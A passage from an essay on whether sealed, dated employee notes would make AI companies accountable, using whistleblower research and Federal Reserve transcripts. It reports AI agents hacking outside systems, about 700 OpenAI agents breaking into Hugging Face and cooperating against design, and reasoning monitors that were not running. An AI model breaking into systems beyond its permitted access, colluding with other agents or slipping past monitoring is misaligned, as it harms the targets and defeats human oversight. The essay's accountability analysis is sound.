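| 14 July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems | Only what they would do next |
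| 18 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack | Nothing about who was responsible, since that was already a fact |

OpenAI says that on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and that it announced this the next day. A note from 18 July blaming OpenAI's models would have been remarkable evidence that an employee knew or suspected the truth before OpenAI made the connection, but it would not have been a prediction, because the attack had already happened. A note from 1 June saying that a model "will reach the internet" would not have been a prediction either, because a model had already done so on 26 May.

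Vague notes would have come true too easily. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Koch, Turner and Scorah list further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including ones at a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. A January warning that "some AI company will lose control of a model this year" would therefore have come true at least three times. Its author would deserve some credit for expecting trouble, but the warning wouldn't show that they understood what was wrong at OpenAI.

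The credit a more precise note deserves depends on what informed outsiders expected at the time, which nobody can reconstruct afterward without hindsight. The engineer tries to solve this by recording in the draft that an outsider "would probably say 10%". But the engineer chose that number, and a low one makes the engineer look better. A public forecast from the same week, or estimates collected from a few outsiders before the note is sealed, would be more convincing.

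A note like this one would have counted as foresight:

> 1 April 2026. I think there is a 20% chance that, between today and 31 July 2026, an OpenAI model in internal testing will gain access to another organisation's private systems without that organisation's permission. Ordinary requests to public websites don't count. [Name] will judge this from statements that OpenAI, the other organisation or a government publishes by 31 July 2027. If those statements don't settle it, the result is "unknown". This is the second forecast I have sealed this year.

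The note doesn't have to name Hugging Face to count as borne out, but it wouldn't show that its author foresaw the incident's scale. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and many of them cooperated despite being meant to work separately. An author who had predicted that cooperation in April would deserve much more credit, because far fewer people would have expected it.

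The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring seem to have diagnosed an existing weakness, a kind of claim that evidence can confirm even if it predicts nothing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning didn't run on the evaluations involved, and says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. So the employees were right about the weakness, whether or not they predicted what would come of it. A sealed note can contain both diagnoses and predictions, and they should be judged separately.

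The judge would also have needed independent evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages of analysis could help settle a forecast about the breach itself, but the judge would have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for a claim about what staff saw in May or June.

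OpenAI may be right to admit that it should have responded sooner, but it made that judgment knowing the outcome, which the on-call staff didn't know when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June. The public also doesn't know how many similar alerts had led to nothing serious. If the staff had written down that day how likely they thought a serious breach was, and why, investigators could have judged the decision by what they believed at the time.

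## Whether sealed records would make companies more accountable after an incident

Even if a note proves the engineer right, it doesn't oblige anyone at the company to explain why the test environment stayed as it was. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the AI company or someone who works there, and the forum could be a court, a regulator, the company's board or, more loosely, the public.

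By this definition, opening a note isn't enough to hold anyone accountable. It provides information, which Bovens regards as a prerequisite, but no particular forum has to examine it. The consequences can be informal, since many ombudsmen can't punish anybody and bad publicity can end a career. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the company can say as little as it likes.

A note may be more useful against what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum can respond by blaming the whole organisation, its top executive, every member, or each person for their own part. Bovens thinks the last is the most morally adequate, but it requires evidence about individuals. The engineer could supply some by recording which manager received the internal report on 27 February.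 Since naming a colleague can be unfair, the engineer should put the name in a separate paragraph of the Merkle tree and open that paragraph only if a forum asks for it.

The argument that sealed records would make AI companies more accountable has five premises:

1. Employees foresee the risks that matter.
2. They would record them candidly.
3. Somebody would open the records after an incident.
4. A court, regulator, board or the public would act on them.
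5. Expecting this, companies would take more care beforehand.

A record can have an effect after an incident only if the first four conditions all hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold 41% of the time, and at 50% each, 6% of the time. The fifth condition matters most, because more care beforehand could prevent the incident.

### Who sees wrongdoing and reports it

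The cases of Boisjoly and the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives show that staff sometimes see a danger early, but not how often, because there are no warnings to find when an incident surprised everyone at the company.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers broader evidence. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US non-profit. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. They marked a field unclear where the evidence was thin, which is why many of their results are ranges. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

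At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. This only partly supports the first premise, because the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, so most of the whistleblowers were describing something that already existed. Their reports were more like an engineer's knowledge that nobody reads the alerts at night than an engineer's estimate of a 30% chance of a breach by December.

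At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive, though often not their only one. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as selfless, so Beri and Baker checked their accounts against other people's. If their figures are roughly right, a company that looks for a grudge behind a sealed note will often find one, but a reader can infer little from the grudge about whether the warning was sound.

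Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. The sample almost certainly doesn't represent all whistleblowers, because someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and add that many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan well. Even if the sample were representative, four out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%. Nearly a quarter of the first signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, although signing it was much safer than whistleblowing.

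The biggest limitation is that the lists include only people whose reports succeeded, not employees whose reports went nowhere or who kept quiet. Sealed records are meant largely for these last two groups, and we can't learn how they would behave from a study of successful whistleblowers.

The study suggests when a dated record would be useful. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half of them went first to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. Months or years can pass between the first report and the last, and by then the organisation may claim that the employee never raised the matter internally, or did so only after a quarrel. A reply from the manager would show that the employee did raise it, and a hash of the first internal report would help to show that the report was written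 before the quarrel.

### What delayed publication did at the Federal Reserve

An episode at the US Federal Reserve came close to testing the second premise, candour. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks when every seat is filled. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed that nothing else was kept. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress for the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones.

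From November 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee expected the public to read their words five years later. Like the author of a time-locked note, they couldn't take those words back. The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that under such a rule the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee disagree less when outsiders can read their debates. In its model, members who care about their careers are less willing to disagree under those conditions. An early version of the study (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported that members did become less willing to voice disagreement, both about the current interest rate and about the likely direction of the next change.

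The raw counts show the same pattern. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compared 32 meetings from 1989–92 with 32 from 1994–97. Voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal 48 times in the first period and 27 times in the second. Among the governors, the number fell from 17 to five.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to measure what members said in the four years before and after the change. They studied the 19 people who were on the committee when it happened. They also separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from its discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal.

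Comparing meetings before and after the change could mislead, because the economy changed too. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. The last column below compares a newcomer with someone who had 20 more years at the Fed.

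| Policy discussion | Average change after November 1993 | Newcomers' change relative to veterans' |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Words | +29.9% | No clear difference |
| Numbers mentioned | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members spoke less often but at greater length, and newcomers in particular asked fewer questions and agreed with the chairman more. But when discussing the economy, newcomers cited many more numbers than before and raised a wider range of topics, compared with veterans. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers were preparing more. Newcomers also gained influence, as their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up more of the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from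 conformity.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt there was much harm. In every transcript from 1978 to 2007, they counted the sentences containing words associated with reasoning. Their share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan took over in 1987. Once they controlled for leadership and other factors, publication had no significant effect. They also point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already rare and that new members with moderate views had joined.

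These findings can all be true, because a member can give good reasons for agreeing with the chairman, and counting reasoning words wouldn't detect an objection the member chose not to raise. The drop in questions from newcomers is the most worrying result for a safety team, where the most junior person may be the one who has read the logs.

The transcripts also revealed disagreement that the official votes did not show. Using corrected figures, *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found that voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. *Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) also found widespread "hidden dissent" in the transcripts. So a delayed record can tell outsiders more than they would otherwise know, even when it changes what people say.

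The Fed recorded everyone at its committee meetings, whereas the engineer chooses to write a note. The note should therefore benefit from the homework effect, since someone who expects strangers to check a forecast has reason to prepare it well. Any loss of candour would mostly affect colleagues who suspect that someone is recording what they say.

The engineer might still write down a different probability from the one they believe. Hansen and colleagues summarise theories in which people who are unsure of their own ability copy the consensus, while those who are sure of it may exaggerate to stand out. An engineer who believes the probability is 30% might therefore write 10% if unsure of their ability, or 60% if sure of it. Scoring all of an engineer's forecasts together would penalise both habits, but only if the engineer seals enough of them.

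### From an opened record to a forum that acts

The Fed's transcripts are also relevant to the third premise, that somebody would open the records. The transcripts stayed in the files for well over a decade because outsiders couldn't demand documents they had never heard of, and the Fed released them only under political pressure. Outsiders couldn't ask for a sealed note known only to its author either. A public count of sealed records would therefore be useful even if it didn't prevent selective opening, because a court or regulator would know there was something to ask for.

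Employees who write sealed notes will often have good reasons not to open them. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Four received death threats. Famous cases probably involve worse treatment than ordinary ones, but an engineer deciding whether to open a note will have read about the famous ones.

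The fourth premise, that a forum would act, looks the weakest. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, and the true figure could be as high as 83%. They had some reason for doubt. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because many tips are useless and an award can come years after the tip. But the team that sorts the tips reportedly has only 30 to 50 employees, or about 500 to 830 tips per employee per year. If sealed notes arrived at that rate after an incident, a good one could easily go unread.

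Journalists can also miss a story when each source has only part of it. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson describes three whistleblowers who each knew part of how Meta was moderating posts about the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out. By contrast, people believed Christopher Wylie without a cryptographic hash when he broke a confidentiality agreement to reveal that his former employer, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts how his disclosures set off several federal inquiries.

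Forums also differ in what they can compel. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 asking why it had dismissed three safety researchers, but a company can decline to answer a letter. A court can enforce a subpoena like the one from Alabama's attorney general. A board can dismiss an executive but may choose not to. The public can only embarrass a company into answering, and a dated note would help it do that.

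The first question in all of these forums will be who saw the warning, because a warning that no manager received is weak evidence that the company had notice.

### Whether companies would take more care beforehand

Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them often adjust their conduct in advance. The Fed studies support this, since members changed how they prepared and spoke even though publication was five years away. But those members knew the transcripts would quote them by name. An AI executive can't know what a sealed note says or whether one exists, and may expect to leave the company before the note is opened. The Fed studies also measured only what members said, not whether interest-rate decisions improved.

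A rough calculation shows how large the threatened punishment would have to be. Suppose again that repairing the test environment costs $2 million and cuts the risk of a breach from 30% to 5%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance each that an employee has recorded the weakness, that the record is opened after a breach, and that a forum then punishes the company for ignoring it. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of punishment if a breach happens, or 3.75% overall without the repair. For the threat alone to justify the repair, the punishment would have to cost the company about $53 million. If each of the three chances were 80%, about $13 million would be enough.

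Either figure is far above the $1 million maximum fine per violation under SB 53. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost much more than the fine, but a company that fears them already has a reason to make the repair. A sealed record adds only the extra cost of having ignored a warning.

The forum also has to punish the right conduct. Beri and Baker cite economic work showing that if false reports succeed too often, companies expect punishment whatever they do, so they have less reason to obey the rules. Blaming a company merely because somebody had warned of a breach would have the same effect. In the first calculation above, punishing the company even when it had repaired the weakness would raise the necessary penalty from $53 million to $64 million. Some employee will have predicted almost any incident, so a regulator should ask what the company did about the weakness, not just whether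 a warning existed.

### Objections and replies

A company that fears sealed records may tell its staff to write less. Swank and colleagues model why a group might do this. Able people tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement makes everyone look less competent. If the public can read the formal debate, members hold the real one beforehand and then present a united front. Something like this seems to have happened at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors had "a much truer give-and-take" among themselves, without the regional presidents, on the day before a committee meeting. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards, with regional presidents casting the rest.

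If managers move their discussions to the phone, the engineer can still write a note at home but will know less about what they decided. The main restraint on companies moving discussions off the record is that doing so excludes people. In Swank and colleagues' model, a decision made in advance by only some members can be worse because it uses less information. A manager who keeps safety arguments off the record may also keep out the engineer who understands the test environment. Regulators could help by requiring a short written reason for each decision to continue a test after an alert, so that failing to record one would break a rule.

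Employees may also write to protect themselves. If everyone who works on a model seals a vague warning before its release, they can all escape blame afterwards without anyone having learned anything. Counting each author's notes and scoring their forecasts would discourage this. Asking every author what they did about the danger would help even more. If an engineer claims to have foreseen a breach but can't point to a report, an email or a conversation in which they raised it, their note protected only themselves.

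The objection about rivals and litigants is harder to answer. Suppose one company encourages its staff to seal their concerns and has 40 notes, while a competitor discourages it and has none. After similar incidents, lawyers will have far more to use against the first company, although it may have been more careful. Lawmakers could limit how courts use the notes. American aviation has a similar compromise. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. But if a sealed note could never be used against the company, the fourth premise would fail. A reasonable compromise would let regulators and injured people use the notes while keeping technical details from competitors.

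Colleagues may stop trusting someone who might be recording their mistakes, and the newcomers' silence at the Fed suggests that this is a real problem. Following a 2014 review, the Bank of England limits it by publishing transcripts of only the second day of its interest-rate discussions, after eight years, according to LSE. An AI team could likewise keep its brainstorming off the record and have everyone seal a short forecast just before a major test. If the whole team does it, nobody looks like an informer, and a manager who expected the test to be safe has a dated record too. An engineer who seals notes alone can reduce the harm by writing about systems and leaving out colleagues' remarks.

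Opening a sealed record after an incident is too late if the harm can't be undone, as when a model helps someone kill thousands of people. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning court to read it. A sealed record helps with such dangers only if it changes conduct beforehand or somebody reads it in time, so an engineer should never seal a warning about mass deaths and wait. But many problems do harm more than once. In the 19 cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of ongoing wrongdoing, it had typically lasted about three years. Several AI companies have had models break into outside systems without causing a disaster. A note that opens after a small breach and explains the weakness could prevent a larger one.

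### The engineer's note in three designs

Suppose the engineer's manager did nothing about the internal report of 27 February. On 2 March the engineer could hash a note privately, or deposit it with a lawyer or a nonprofit such as Psst. If a statutory deposit office like the one sketched earlier existed, the engineer could send the note there instead.

| | Private hash | Lawyer or nonprofit | Statutory office |
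|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the note before September | Nobody | A lawyer, at once or after a match | The office's staff |
| Who decides whether to open it | The engineer | The engineer, with advice | The office |
| Who must explain the company's conduct | Nobody | Nobody, until a court or agency takes up the case | The company |
| Most likely failure | The engineer loses the file or the nerve | No match, or no forum interested | The office has too many notes and too few staff |

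With a private hash, nothing happens until September, so the risk of a breach stays at 30%. After the incident, the engineer can send a journalist the text and the nonce, and the journalist can confirm the date in a minute. That may be enough to contradict an executive who claims that nobody foresaw the incident. But the company can decline to comment, and the engineer bears all the risk of revealing the note, so the engineer may well keep it sealed.

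A lawyer makes more difference in March than in September. A lawyer who read the note immediately could notice that the unread alerts break the company's published safety framework, so the engineer could report a violation rather than a forecast. If a regulator then had a one-in-five chance of getting the weaknesses repaired, the overall risk would fall to 25%. If the engineer instead asks Psst to wait for a match, the note may still be unread in September. After the incident, the lawyer can choose between a court, an agency and a reporter, and can track the deadlines for a retaliation claim. Psst's founders say they wait until a story is more developed than an ordinary tip before taking it to journalists, which should help with the problem of the three Meta whistleblowers. But neither Psst nor a lawyer can make the company answer questions except through a forum with the power to compel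 answers.

The statutory office comes closest to meeting Bovens's definition, provided the law lets it question companies and impose penalties. If the office had to reply within three months, the engineer would hear back by early June. If it got the weaknesses repaired half the time, the risk would fall to 17.5%. In September the office would already have the warning, its own reply and whatever the company had told it, so the company couldn't plausibly say it had never heard of the problem.

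The office would need enough staff to read what it received, so Beri and Baker recommend generous funding. They also recommend anonymous reporting and rewards at least as large as those the SEC pays, which are 10–30% of penalties. They suggest a service to help employees work out whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An underfunded office could be worse than none if employees sent it their warnings and stopped pressing their managers.

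Until such an office exists, an engineer with a serious concern would do best to see a lawyer in March and keep a hash of whatever they send. The hash protects against a later dispute about dates and costs almost nothing, while the lawyer costs more but can tell the engineer which agency might act before September.
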